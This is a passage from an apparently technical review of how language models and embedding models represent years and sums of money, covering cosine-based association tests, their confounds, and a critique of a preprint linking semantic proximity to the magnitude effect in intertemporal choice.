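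The late-layer results may have a simpler explanation. The hidden state at that position determines the rating, so any distance that predicts the ratings should be readable there shortly before the model answers. Nobody changed the neurons or the hidden states to see whether the ratings would change too, so the results don't show that the models use either one to judge time.

### Why future years resemble one another

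The chat models rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. To find out whether text itself might contain this pattern, Li and colleagues turned to three embedding models. They embedded each year from 1525 to 2524 and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. The reference distance fitted best in two of the three models:

| Embedding model | Logarithmic | Edit | Reference |
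|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-embedding-001 (Google) | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Edit distance did better than logarithmic distance in all three, so the spelling of a year strongly affects its vector. Years in the distant past and the distant future formed dense clusters, and future years were unusually similar to one another.

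Li and colleagues suggest that this is probably because little text describes future years. Training text links 1969 to the Moon landing and 1989 to the Berlin Wall, but it has almost nothing to distinguish 2369 from 2389. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They did not count how often each year appears in any training text or check whether poorly documented past years are as similar to one another as future years are.

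Numerical size could account for part of the effect, because the years from 2025 to 2524 span about a fifth less on a logarithmic scale than those from 1525 to 2024. The ratings of plain numbers could help separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues don't use them for this. Shared digits are a less likely cause, since all the future years begin with a 2 and almost all the past ones (95%) begin with a 1.

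If the vectors of distant years contain little specific information because those years are rare in text, the same may be true of very large or unusual sums of money. Such a sum could then lie close to a distant year because both vectors contain little specific information, even without any association between wealth and waiting. This would complicate the hypothesis about money.

### Where the past ends

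In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used verb tense to test which years a model treats as future, something that similarity between years does not indicate. They gave models the words "In 1960 there", varying the year, and compared the probability of "was" or "were" with that of "is", "are" or "will". Across 13 models not yet trained to follow instructions, the first year for which the past tense was less likely fell within an average of 0.85 years of the end of their training data.

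This test links calendar dates to words, and the researchers did check the training text for it. In the second-stage training data of the open model OLMo 2, the boundary was at 2024, based on counts of the same phrase. The boundary was at 2023 for the 1B version of the model and at 2024 for the 7B version.

The boundary differs from the reference point in *The Other Mind*. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verbs switch at 2022, whereas ratings from the larger Llama 3.1 70B gave a reference point of 2010. The most frequent year in OLMo 2's main training data was 2008 or 2010, depending on the stage. The ratings may therefore distinguish most finely between years around those that text covers most heavily, regardless of where the model places the present. Confirming this would require counts from Llama's own training data.

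A model also doesn't have a single "now". One version of OLMo 2 1B had been trained with the current year stated in its instructions. When van Adrichem and colleagues changed the stated year and asked the model for the current year, it gave the new one in 94.6% of 351 cases, but the tense boundary moved to the new year in only 1.7% of them. The boundary also depends on the year being written as a number. When the prompt named an event instead, such as the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina (held in 2026), OLMo 2 favoured the past tense, although its training data ended in 2023.

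The test groups the present with the future, because English uses "is" for both ("in 2030 there is an election"). This is a serious limitation for studying intertemporal choice, which depends on the difference between money now and money later.

One of their experiments does connect plain numbers to time. In OLMo 2 7B, they found a single direction in the hidden states that controls the verb's tense. When they replaced the value along this direction with the value from a sentence about another year, the tense changed to match that year. This worked at the last token of the year, between layers 4 and 22. A random direction had no systematic effect. They then took the replacement value from a number in a calculation, such as the 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789". In five early layers, the verb took the tense that fits the number read as a year over 90% of the time. This fell to 72% at layer 16 and 15%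 at layer 24.

The model's early layers represent a four-digit number in much the same way whether or not it is a date, and only later layers distinguish dates from other numbers. Because the experiment changed the hidden states, it shows that this shared direction can affect the output. But the researchers had to move the number's value into a sentence about a year to produce the effect, and they did not test sums of money. The overlap may already have gone by the later layers, where a model would have combined an amount with its dollar sign and the rest of the offer.

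## How to measure whether an amount lies near the future

A model's representations of numbers and dates can overlap even if large sums are no nearer to the future than small ones. Testing whether large sums are nearer requires a set of amounts, a list of words for the future, another for the present, a model to supply the vectors, and a formula to turn the vectors into a score. A poor choice of any of these can create an apparent association between large sums and the future, or hide a real one.

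### Two scores for one amount

Suppose a researcher picks eight small sums between $5 and $40, eight large ones between $5,000 and $40,000, some future words ("later", "eventually", "someday") and some present words ("now", "today", "immediately"). An embedding model turns each of them into a vector. The first score for an amount w is its average cosine similarity to the future words f minus its average similarity to the present words p:

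s(w) = mean cos(w, f) − mean cos(w, p)

The subtraction removes any closeness to talk about time in general.

The score comes from the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as quickly as they can. People sort faster when two categories they already link, such as flowers and pleasant words, share a response. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

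In a toy example with two-number vectors, "future" is (0, 1), "now" is (1, 0), $10 is (0.8, 0.6) and $10,000 is (0.6, 0.8). All four have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. $10 has a similarity of 0.6 to "future" and 0.8 to "now", so its score is −0.2. For $10,000 the two similarities are swapped, so its score is +0.2.

The second score uses an axis from the present to the future. The researcher subtracts the average present vector from the average future vector, which gives an axis a, and measures how far along it each amount lies:

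projection = (w · a) / ‖a‖

In the toy example, a is (−1, 1), and the projections are −0.14 for $10 and +0.14 for $10,000. When all the vectors have length 1, the two scores rank the amounts identically. They can disagree when lengths vary, because lengthening a vector moves its projection further along the axis but doesn't change its cosine. The choice may matter little in practice, since *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) notes that several scores of this family have given similar results in earlier work.

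### Testing the difference by permutation

WEAT then compares the two groups of amounts. The effect size d is the average score of the large sums minus that of the small sums, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Its maximum is 2. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

To calculate the p-value, the researcher ignores the labels "large" and "small", divides the 16 amounts into two groups of eight in every possible way (there are 12,870), and counts how often the difference between the groups exceeds the real one. With only four amounts in each group, there are 70 divisions. If the real division is included in the count, p cannot fall below 1/70, or about 0.014, however strong the association. A large d therefore does not guarantee a small p, as *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) points out.

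A large d can come with a narrow gap, because d measures how cleanly the groups separate. The two toy amounts have the maximum d of 2, and they would still have it if their scores were −0.001 and +0.001.

The p-value also has a narrower meaning than in psychology, because the test has no human subjects and the p-value reflects variation between words, not people. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) explain this in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the WEAT paper. They found that flower names lay closer than insect names to pleasant words (d = 1.50, p < 10⁻⁷). Amounts raise a further difficulty, because the large sums in a test tend to look alike. If all eight large sums contain a comma and the small ones do not, a permutation test can show that the groups differ but not whether size or the comma is responsible.

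*Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that WEAT can confirm an association but cannot prove that there is none, so a null result is less informative than a positive one. Positive results also call for some caution, since WEAT systematically overestimates bias, according to a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues cited in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024).

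### A component that all the vectors share

Adding a third coordinate of 3 to every vector in the toy example turns "future" into (0, 1, 3) and "now" into (1, 0, 3), and raises all four lengths to √10. The similarity of $10 is then (0.6 + 9)/10 = 0.96 to "future" and (0.8 + 9)/10 = 0.98 to "now". The score of $10 shrinks from −0.2 to −0.02, and that of $10,000 shrinks to +0.02. The amounts still differ in the same way, but the shared coordinate dominates every cosine, so a little noise could outweigh the difference. The projections stay at −0.14 and +0.14, because the shared coordinate cancels when "now" is subtracted from "future".

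An uneven shared component distorts the scores more. If "now" and $10,000 have a third coordinate of 3, while "future" and $10 have a third coordinate of 1, the scores become −0.05 for $10 and −0.11 for $10,000. The large sum then appears further from the future than the small one. The axis score also reverses, even though the time information in the first two coordinates is unchanged.

Real models have shared components of this kind, a property called anisotropy. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, found a median cosine similarity of 0.833 between pairs of papers. Removing the average vector and the main direction of variation lowered the median to −0.010. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured the average similarity of randomly chosen vectors in seven older models. The average was 0.06 in word2vec, a set of word embeddings,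 0.82 in BERT, and 0.997 in GPT-2, where almost all vectors point the same way.

Ono and colleagues corrected the vectors by whitening:

z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector over a large sample of text and Σ describes how the vectors vary around it. Subtracting μ is called centring. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) then rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. In ten standard WEATs on each of the seven models, whitening changed the statistical significance of 22 of the 70 results. Twelve associations disappeared and ten emerged.

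Whitening changed some results drastically. GPT-2 appeared to link weapons with pleasant words and musical instruments with unpleasant ones before whitening (d = −0.87), and the reverse after it (d = 1.05). The standard test most similar to the question about money compares mental and physical illnesses with words for "temporary" and "permanent". Whitening raised d on this test from −0.01 to 1.55 in GPT-2. The amount of anisotropy did not reliably predict how many results changed. RoBERTa had an average similarity of 0.95, but only one of its ten results changed.

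Whitening made GPT-2's cosine similarities agree better with human ratings of word pairs, raising the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. The case for whitening is weaker for embedding models, whose developers train them for comparison by cosine. In the two models closest to that type, Ono and colleagues found no reliable change on word pairs and slightly worse results on sentences. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that full whitening worsened results for every model tested, while removing the average direction gave small, reliable gains in models where that direction was strong. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 measures of similarity on 19 models and found that plain cosine worked best wherever the vectors were well spread out, as they are in embedding models fine-tuned for search.

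Centring is therefore the safer correction for an embedding model, while whitening is easier to justify for the hidden states of a chat model. The average used for centring should come from a broad sample of text. Centring the toy vectors on their own average would inflate the scores to −1.39 and +1.39, because it would also remove what the four expressions genuinely have in common.

### Shared characters

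After centring, the similarity between two expressions may still reflect their spelling. Marjieh and colleagues found that chat models mix spelling with size when they rate numbers. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) found much the same problem in 24 embedding models, from older BERT-based designs to recent ones built on large language models.

They embedded phrases such as "5 meters" for length, mass, volume and time, over ranges that included 0 to 10 and 1 to 100,000. They took each phrase in turn as an anchor, ranked the others by cosine similarity to it and by true distance from it, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, this is

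τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

where C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −1. Opitz and Michail multiply the result by 100.

The best model, multilingual-e5-large-instruct, scored 50.3, and the average was 35.8. The best model ordered 75% of pairs correctly and the average model 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Size did not help. The smallest of three Qwen3 embedding models scored 38.4, and the largest, with 13 times as many weights, scored 37.2. In the two models examined most closely, 2.5 kilograms was more similar to 7.5 kilograms than to 3 kilograms, apparently because 2.5 and 7.5 both have a decimal point.

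The measure is a little harsh because it defines true distance as the plain difference, so 5 metres counts as closer to 1 metre than to 10. A model with perfect logarithmic spacing would put 5 closer to 10, because that spacing depends on ratios, and would lose points. This penalty can't explain the decimal-point pattern, but it may account for some of the shortfall.

To test the influence of spelling directly, Opitz and Michail took 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000. They compared each pair's embedding similarity with its numerical distance and with its edit distance, counted in characters and in tokens. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity tracked edit distance more closely than numerical distance, but the margin varied widely. For Google's EmbeddingGemma, tau was 51.6 with edit distance and 3.3 with numerical distance. For all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the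 most downloaded models, it was 27.7 (by characters) and 26.1.

The vectors might contain the quantities even if cosine similarity obscures them. Opitz and Michail therefore trained a linear model to predict true distance from the absolute difference between two vectors at each entry. On phrases held out from training, the average tau rose only from 33.4 to 36.4. No embedding model scored above 52, and five got worse. They conclude that poor calibration alone doesn't explain the poor match. However, they tested only one kind of recalibration. Their linear model could weight entries differently, but absolute differences discard the signs that a probe needs to combine many entries into a single direction for size. Davies and colleagues used ordinary linear models on single embeddings and recovered some kinds of numbers well.

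None of these tests involved money, but shared digits could distort a test that does. If the future list contains "in 10 years", $10 and $10,000 share digits with it and $25 does not. The simplest control is to keep digits out of the time words and to give small and large sums the same leading digits, such as $37 and $37,000. Another is to write the amounts in words, but the notation can also affect similarity. In the smallest Qwen3 model, "nine liters" was unlike every quantity written in digits, including "9 liters". An association that appears in both notations is more credible than one that appears in only one.

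### The length of the numeral

Large sums usually have more digits, and longer numerals are often harder for embedding models to interpret. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. Across 18 number formats, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose, and for four-digit whole numbers it was exactly 50%.

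Carefully chosen amounts can separate the effect of a numeral's length from the effect of its value. The value barely changes from $999 to $1,000, but the numeral gains a digit and a comma. The value grows almost tenfold from $1,000 to $9,999, but the format stays the same. If the future score jumps at the first step and stays flat over the second, the model is responding to the format. Writing the same sum as "$1000", "$1,000" and "$1,000.00" also tests whether format affects the score.

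Results from Deng and colleagues suggest two more ways the measurement could mislead. First, accuracy was markedly higher on questions about values above a threshold than on those about values below it, which would happen if larger numbers lay closer to financial questions of every kind. This general closeness would cancel in a difference score if it applied equally to both word lists, which the researcher can check by running the test with two lists unrelated to time. Second, some amounts look like years. In one financial embedding model, the vectors in the input table were short for very small numbers and for some around 1800 and 2000, and earlier research links short vectors to frequent tokens. Numbers like 2000 are probably common because they are dates, so $2,000 might lie near words for time for a reason unrelated to money. A careful test would leave out such amounts.

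### Word frequency

Frequency can produce an association even in text that has no meaning. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) scored words by their average similarity to female words minus their average similarity to male ones. Frequent words tended to come out as male. The researchers then shuffled all the words of English Wikipedia five times, so that every word kept its frequency but lost its context, and trained new embeddings on the result. Frequent words still came out as male. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the score reflected the difference in frequency between the female and male words, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in their copy of Wikipedia and "she" 3.5 million.

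Lists of time words probably have the same imbalance, because "now" is much more common than "eventually". Small round sums are also likely to be more common than large ones. If frequent words tend to measure as closer to the list with more frequent words, then $10 will measure as closer to "now", just as the hypothesis predicts. Frequency could also distort the result in the opposite direction. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found that cosine similarity in BERT understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. That would make $10 look further from "now" than it should.

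One control is to match the lists, and the amounts, for frequency. Another is to repeat the shuffling experiment, which is practical for small word embeddings but not for a commercial embedding model whose training text is secret. A third is to leave the vectors aside and count words. Valentini and colleagues recommend

log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

which compares how likely a word x is to occur near words from list A and from list B. It showed no clear dependence on frequency. For money, A would be the future words and B the present words. The drawback is that counts are noisy for rare expressions, as many exact large sums must be, and they miss links that run through a third word.

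### The sentence around the amount

An embedding model can process "$10,000" on its own or inside a carrier sentence such as "You will receive $10,000." The sentence is more natural, but it in effect adds another component that the vectors share, which can obscure the number. Deng and colleagues inserted every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder called John Smith and compared the vectors for neighbouring numbers. The similarities clustered close to 1, well above those for the same numbers alone.

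The wording of the sentence also matters, since "will" adds some future meaning to every amount. A researcher can put every amount into the same set of sentences, none with tense or time words, and subtract the average vector for each sentence. For ordinary words, Ono and colleagues instead averaged each word's vector over up to 20 sentences from Wikipedia. For money, real sentences would bring in the mortgages and pensions that are mentioned with large sums, so the score would measure those contexts as well as the sum, whereas a person facing an intertemporal choice sees only the sum and a date.

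### The choice of words

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who introduced WEAT, took every word list from the psychological study they were replicating. Their results still depended on the list: the same first names gave an effect size (d) of 1.50 with one set of pleasant and unpleasant words and 1.28 with another. There is no equivalent standard list for money now and money later, so a researcher could try different lists until one gave the desired result.

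Words for the future can differ from words for the present in more than time. "Long-term" and "maturity" belong to the formal language of finance, as large sums do, while "now" and "today" fit any conversation. A researcher can guard against this by fixing the word lists in advance, repeating the test with other lists, and dropping one word at a time. A researcher can also add words for the past. If large sums lie as close to "long ago" as to "someday", the score reflects distance from the present in either direction, which poorly explains willingness to wait.

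A sensible choice of words can still fail to reveal an association that people have, as a study of time and emotion shows. In *Mental association of time and valence*, Ulrich, de la Vega and colleagues (2023) asked German speakers to sort words about the past or future and words with a positive or negative meaning. In three experiments, people were 170 to 193 milliseconds faster when future and positive words shared one response and past and negative words shared the other than when the pairings were switched. In a survey, 1,047 people also rated the future words more positively than the past ones (d = 0.53).

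Ulrich and colleagues then looked for the same link in three sets of German word vectors built from a large collection of web pages. They computed the cosine similarity between every time word and every emotional word. In all three sets, past words were closer than future words to both positive and negative words. Testing only the negative words would therefore have seemed to reproduce the human result. The proper test is whether the gap between positive and negative words differs between past and future, and it did in only one of the three sets (p = 0.026). Ulrich and colleagues conclude that the association is unlikely to come from experience with language.

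That conclusion is too strong, since this kind of test can't prove that an association is absent and the study did not correct for shared components or word frequency. But the study is a useful precedent for money because a link that was strong in people barely appeared in the cosine similarities. Failing to find large sums near the future therefore would not prove that people, or models trained on their writing, don't connect the two.

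### The model that makes the choice

These controls improve the measurement of one model's vectors, usually an embedding model's. To measure the chat model that makes the choice, a researcher has to recompute the score from its hidden states at the tokens of the amount while it reads the actual offer. The shared component needs particular attention here because GPT-2's hidden states were the most anisotropic vectors that Ono and colleagues measured. They used only the final layer, but an association might exist in the middle layers and disappear by the last, where the model is preparing its next word.

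## The evidence that large sums lie near words for the future

The claim that large sums lie near words for the future comes from an analysis of "LLM embedding spaces" in *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations*, a PsyArXiv preprint. According to its abstract, language models show the magnitude, sign and hidden-zero framing effects, as people do. Unlike people, they discount exponentially rather than hyperbolically and show no decimal effect. Ian Ballard presented the work at the University of California, Riverside, in January 2026, in a talk listed as Ballard (2026), *Large Language Models reproduce human framing effects in inter temporal choice*.

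The abstract does not name the models or describe the tasks, and it gives no effect sizes, test statistics or word lists. It also mentions no controls for shared digits, word frequency or the format of the amounts. "Embedding spaces" could mean input embeddings, hidden states or the output of a separate embedding model, so it is unclear whether the finding concerns the models that made the choices.

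*CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments adapted for language models, gives an example of such a task. Option 1 is "Receive 500 dollars now", option 2 is "Receive 550 dollars in 12 months", and the model completes the sentence "I prefer option". A second version uses 5,000 and 5,500 dollars, and a third replaces "Receive" with "Pay". The sums change with each question, and the prompt includes the earlier questions and their answers.

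### Whether models are repeating published findings

A model might show the magnitude effect merely because its training data includes papers, textbooks and blog posts that describe it. The preprint argues against this explanation because the models do not show hyperbolic discounting or the decimal effect, as people do. Both are also described in the published literature, so a model that was reproducing the literature should show them too. Ballard draws a slightly broader conclusion, that the behaviour is not merely inherited from descriptions of such effects anywhere in the training data, including outside published papers.

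The argument is effective against the idea that models copy the whole human pattern. It is less effective against the idea that they recall only part of it, especially for the decimal effect, which is obscure. Scholten and colleagues describe three experiments on this effect in their review of ways to reduce discounting, all by the same team. A model could have learned about the magnitude effect from hundreds of texts and about the decimal effect from almost none.

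The absence of hyperbolic discounting is better evidence because the effect is famous, but knowing about it would not help a model choose an answer to a particular question. Someone who has read that people are more patient about large sums has a reason to choose $5,500 in a year over $5,000 now. Reading that people discount hyperbolically gives no such reason, because the answer depends on the discount rate. The hyperbolic shape appears only when a researcher compares answers across several delays, so a model that answers each question separately may not produce it, even if it can describe it perfectly.

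Exponential discounting could also come from text. Compound interest is exponential. At 10% a year, $500 grows to $550 after one year and $605 after two. A model could have learned from financial writing to compare every offer with a fixed interest rate, which would make it discount exponentially. It would apply the same rate to every sum, so it would not show a magnitude effect. People's hyperbolic curve may come partly from the difficulty of the calculations, as work by Enke, Graeber and Oprea suggests. If so, a model that can do them easily might lack that curve, whatever the source of its other biases.

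The two differences therefore make wholesale copying unlikely, but they don't rule out recall as the source of the three shared effects. A stronger test would use a framing effect that nobody has studied in people, because the training text could not contain the result.

### Two rules for turning closeness into a choice

Even if large sums lie closer to words for the future, that alone does not imply a magnitude effect, because both sums in a choice grow together. A prediction requires a rule that turns each sum's closeness to those words into a preference, and the abstract does not include one. The two rules below are reconstructions and do not come from the preprint.

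Suppose that closeness to the future rises with the logarithm of the amount, in line with the roughly logarithmic spacing of numbers that several studies found in hidden states:

c(A) = b·log A

Here c(A) is the closeness of an amount A, b is a positive constant and the logarithm is natural. Closeness could then push a model toward the later option in two ways:

- **The option rule.** The model judges each option by its own closeness to the future. The push is the difference between the later sum L and the sooner sum S, which is c(L) − c(S) = b·log(L/S).
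- **The prompt rule.** The model leans toward the later option when the whole prompt is close to the future. The push is the average closeness of the two sums, (c(L) + c(S))/2.

The table applies both rules to two choices that double the money, with b set to an invented value of 0.1.

| Choice | Closeness of sooner sum | Closeness of later sum | Push under option rule | Push under prompt rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
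| $15 now or $30 later | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| $1,500 now or $3,000 later | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Under the option rule, the push is the same at both stakes because it depends only on the ratio between the sums. Under the prompt rule, it more than doubles from the small stakes to the large ones. Suppose a model would wait for three times as much money without the push, and the push is added to log(L/S). Under the option rule, the model would wait for about 2.7 times as much at both stakes. Under the prompt rule, it would need about 2.2 times as much at the small stakes and 1.4 times at the large ones, so it would take the $15 now but wait for the $3,000, which is the magnitude effect.

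The option rule could still produce a magnitude effect if closeness to the future rose faster than the logarithm of the amount. For example, if closeness rose in proportion to the amount, the gap between $1,500 and $3,000 would be a hundred times the gap between $15 and $30. If closeness rose more slowly than the logarithm, the option rule would make models less patient as the stakes grew. The reported finding that large sums are closer to the future than small ones is consistent with both of these cases and with a logarithmic rise. Distinguishing between the three would require measurements at many amounts.

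A sudden jump in closeness to the future would also distinguish the option rule from the prompt rule. Suppose sums of $1,000 or more are closer to the future merely because they contain a comma. One choice is between $900 sooner and $1,080 later, and another is between $1,100 sooner and $1,320 later, so waiting adds 20% in both. Under the option rule, patience should peak in the first choice, where only the later sum has a comma, and fall in the second. Under the prompt rule, patience should be higher in the second choice, where both sums have a comma.

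### Why a future-leaning prompt would favour waiting

The prompt rule correctly predicts the magnitude effect, but it doesn't explain why a general lean toward the future would favour the later option. The model answers the *CogBench* prompts with an option's number, so the lean would have to make "2" more likely than "1".

One possible explanation is that the model responds to how well each sum fits its date. A sum close to words for the future would fit "in 12 months" well and "now" badly. Its closeness would therefore push the model towards the later option, whichever option contained the sum. The total push would be c(L) + c(S), twice the push under the prompt rule. The model would then show a magnitude effect even though it judged each option separately.

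Adding an unrelated sum to the prompt could test this explanation against the prompt rule. Suppose a prompt mentions that a neighbour's house cost $400,000 and then offers $15 now or $30 later. Under the prompt rule, mentioning the house should make the model choose the $30 more often. This explanation predicts no change, because the fit between each sum and its date stays the same. The prompt rule also implies that, in a format like that of *CogBench*, a small-stakes question should get more patient answers after a series of large-stakes ones.

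Irrelevant material can influence models' financial choices. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had models choose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but barely changed the models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good. Zheng attributes this difference to the sentiment of the content the models retrieved. The result makes the prompt rule more plausible, though the study tested images and risk rather than sums and delays.

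### A push or a lower discount rate

Both rules treat closeness as a fixed push toward the later option. This fits poorly with the preprint's finding that models discount exponentially, because an exponential discounter has the same rate at every delay, and a fixed push would make the rate appear to rise with delay. Without a push, an exponential discounter with a rate k of 0.01 a day is indifferent between the options when log(L/S) = 0.01·D, where D is the delay in days. A push of 0.15 changes the condition to log(L/S) = 0.01·D − 0.15. A researcher who estimated k from the model's answers would then get 0.005 a day at a delay of 30 days and about 0.0096 at 360 days.

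The conflict disappears if a sum's closeness to words for the future lowers the discount rate itself. The model would then discount exponentially at any given stakes, but with a lower k for larger sums. The difference between the option and prompt rules would also matter less. An immediate sum has no delay to discount, so the closeness of the later sum alone could set k. Since $3,000 is closer to words for the future than $30, the model would show a magnitude effect even if it evaluated each option separately.

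This version fits the reported behaviour better, but how much better depends on the delays the researchers used. Exponential and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart over a month, and a small effect might go unnoticed in the answers. It is also not obvious why closeness to the word "later" would lead a model to discount delayed sums less.

### Predictions for the other three effects

The preprint applies the proximity explanation to framing in general, so it should also explain the other effects. The table shows what each rule predicts if proximity makes a model more likely to choose the later option.

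| Effect | Reported in models | Option rule | Prompt rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Yes | None, if closeness is logarithmic | Yes |
| Sign | Yes | Reversed | Reversed, unless payment words lean toward the present |
| Hidden-zero | Yes | Reversed | Depends on the added words |
| Decimal | No | None, if cents do not alter closeness | None, if cents do not alter closeness |

The sign effect is the hardest for the hypothesis to explain. A model showing it would have to choose the sooner option both when receiving money and when paying the same sums, but a push toward the later option would make it delay both the gain and the payment. Under the option rule, changing "receive" to "pay" does not change the push, because the verb appears in both options and cancels out. Under the prompt rule, the verb could produce the sign effect if "pay" lay close enough to "now", perhaps because people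 often write about bills that are already due.

If closeness lowers the discount rate instead, "pay" would have to lie nearer to words for the future than "receive" does to produce the sign effect. The model would then discount a delayed payment less and prefer to pay now. The same measurement would therefore support one version of the hypothesis and count against the other, but the abstract reports a measurement only for sums of money, not for words about paying and receiving.

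Testing models on large losses could help distinguish these versions. Under the prompt rule, a push toward the later option should make models more willing to postpone large payments than small ones, so they would discount large losses more steeply. A lower discount rate for large sums should make models less willing to postpone large payments than small ones. Anvari and colleagues studied the magnitude effect in people for both losses and gains, so the models' results could be compared with human data.

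The hidden-zero effect depends on added phrases that refer directly to time, such as "$0 in the future" in the sooner option and "$0 today" in the later one. These phrases move the sooner option semantically closer to the future and the later option closer to the present. Under the option rule, this shrinks the difference between the options and should make the model less patient, but the abstract reports that it becomes more patient.

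Under the prompt rule, adding only "$0 in the future" should make a model more patient, and adding only "$0 today" should make it less patient. In people, only the first phrase has an effect, according to *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*. The zeros also complicate the prediction because the logarithm of zero is undefined. If a model treats $0 as a very small sum, both additions also pull the prompt toward the present.

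The absence of a decimal effect is easier to explain, because a choice between $11.00 and $21.00 involves almost the same sums as one between $10.87 and $20.74. With b at 0.1, switching from the round sums to the others changes the push by about 0.001 under the prompt rule and even less under the option rule. If only the size of a sum affects its closeness to the future, neither rule predicts a noticeable decimal effect.

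The format of a sum might also affect how close it lies to words for the future. Round sums may lie closer to "now" because people use them in everyday conversation. If measurements showed that $11.00 was closer to the present than $10.87, the hypothesis would predict a decimal effect, and the absence of one would be evidence against the hypothesis. That absence supports the hypothesis only if the two kinds of sum are equally close to the future.

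The abstract doesn't specify whether the option rule or the prompt rule applies. Its phrase "organization of choice options in semantic space" sounds like the option rule. But if closeness is logarithmic and acts as a push, that rule produces none of the three effects that the models reportedly share with people.

### Whether language could shape people's patience

The preprint's broadest claim is that human biases may also come partly from where the options lie in semantic space. Researchers have usually explained the magnitude effect through self-control or the brain's response to rewards. The preprint adds language as a possible cause. People who often hear about large sums in connection with the future may become more willing to wait for them.

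Similar behaviour in models and people is weak evidence for this, particularly since they differ in two of the five respects the abstract mentions. If people and models share the same associations, those associations do not explain why only people show the decimal effect. Fassbender and colleagues' explanation, that round sums arouse warmer feelings, could account for the difference, but it relies on emotion rather than semantic proximity. The preprint claims only a partial role for language, which leaves room for other causes.

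Evidence for the claim would have to come from people. Researchers could measure how strongly each person associates large sums with the future and check whether those with stronger associations show a larger magnitude effect. They would need to measure the associations directly rather than infer them from word vectors, which can miss a link that is strong in people, as happened in the study by Ulrich and colleagues.

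Experiments on verb tense test more directly whether closeness to future words makes people patient, and their results suggest that it does not. *Not When But Whether*, a study of how English and Dutch speakers refer to the future, describes six experiments in which Banerjee and Urminsky offered people money in the present tense ("you get $10 in a week") or the future tense ("you will get $10 in a week"). Adding "will" had no effect on people's willingness to wait. The test is not decisive, because "will" is so common that its association with the future may be weak, and both versions already contained "in a week".

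The magnitude effect presents a further difficulty because changing the sum changes the stakes as well as the words. *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, a study of people, calls it a context effect for a similar reason, and reserves "framing effect" for cases such as the hidden zero, where only the presentation of the decision changes. The preprint groups both effects under framing. But a person who waits for $3,000 and not for $30 may be responding only to what the money could buy, and not to the words' associations.

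In the same study, the researchers used magnetic stimulation to test whether the magnitude effect depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in self-control, and concluded that it does. Language could still play a role, since self-control could work partly by changing which associations come to mind, but a language-based explanation has to account for the role of this region. The researchers had expected stimulation to affect the magnitude effect more than the hidden-zero effect. Such a difference would have suggested that the two effects have separate causes, but differences between the conditions made the comparison hard to interpret.

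Anvari and colleagues found that the magnitude effect in people shrank when the wording emphasised the relative difference between the sooner and later amounts, even though the sums stayed the same. Attention to percentages explains this directly, because doubling a sum is the same percentage increase whether the sum is small or large. For proximity to explain it, the new wording would also have to weaken the association between large sums and the future. Calculation may also play a part. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) links human choices to a model's training in arithmetic, which suggests an explanation that does not depend on words for time.

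People's behaviour could also produce the association. People may write about large sums alongside mortgages and pensions because they already plan further ahead when more money is at stake. The association would then exist in text even if it had no influence on anyone's choices. An experiment could separate these possibilities by teaching one group to associate an unfamiliar currency with future words and another to associate it with present words, then offering everyone the same choices in that currency at a known exchange rate. If the association itself makes people patient, those who learned the future words should wait more often.

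## Whether models' choices show the pattern, and other explanations for it

The framing preprint reports that models are more patient about large sums than small ones, which is the pattern that semantic proximity is meant to explain. Three other recent studies of how models choose between money now and money later can't confirm this pattern, because none of them isolated the effect of the reward's size. They did find large differences between models, including some that respond to delay in the wrong direction.

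### Accepting less for a longer wait

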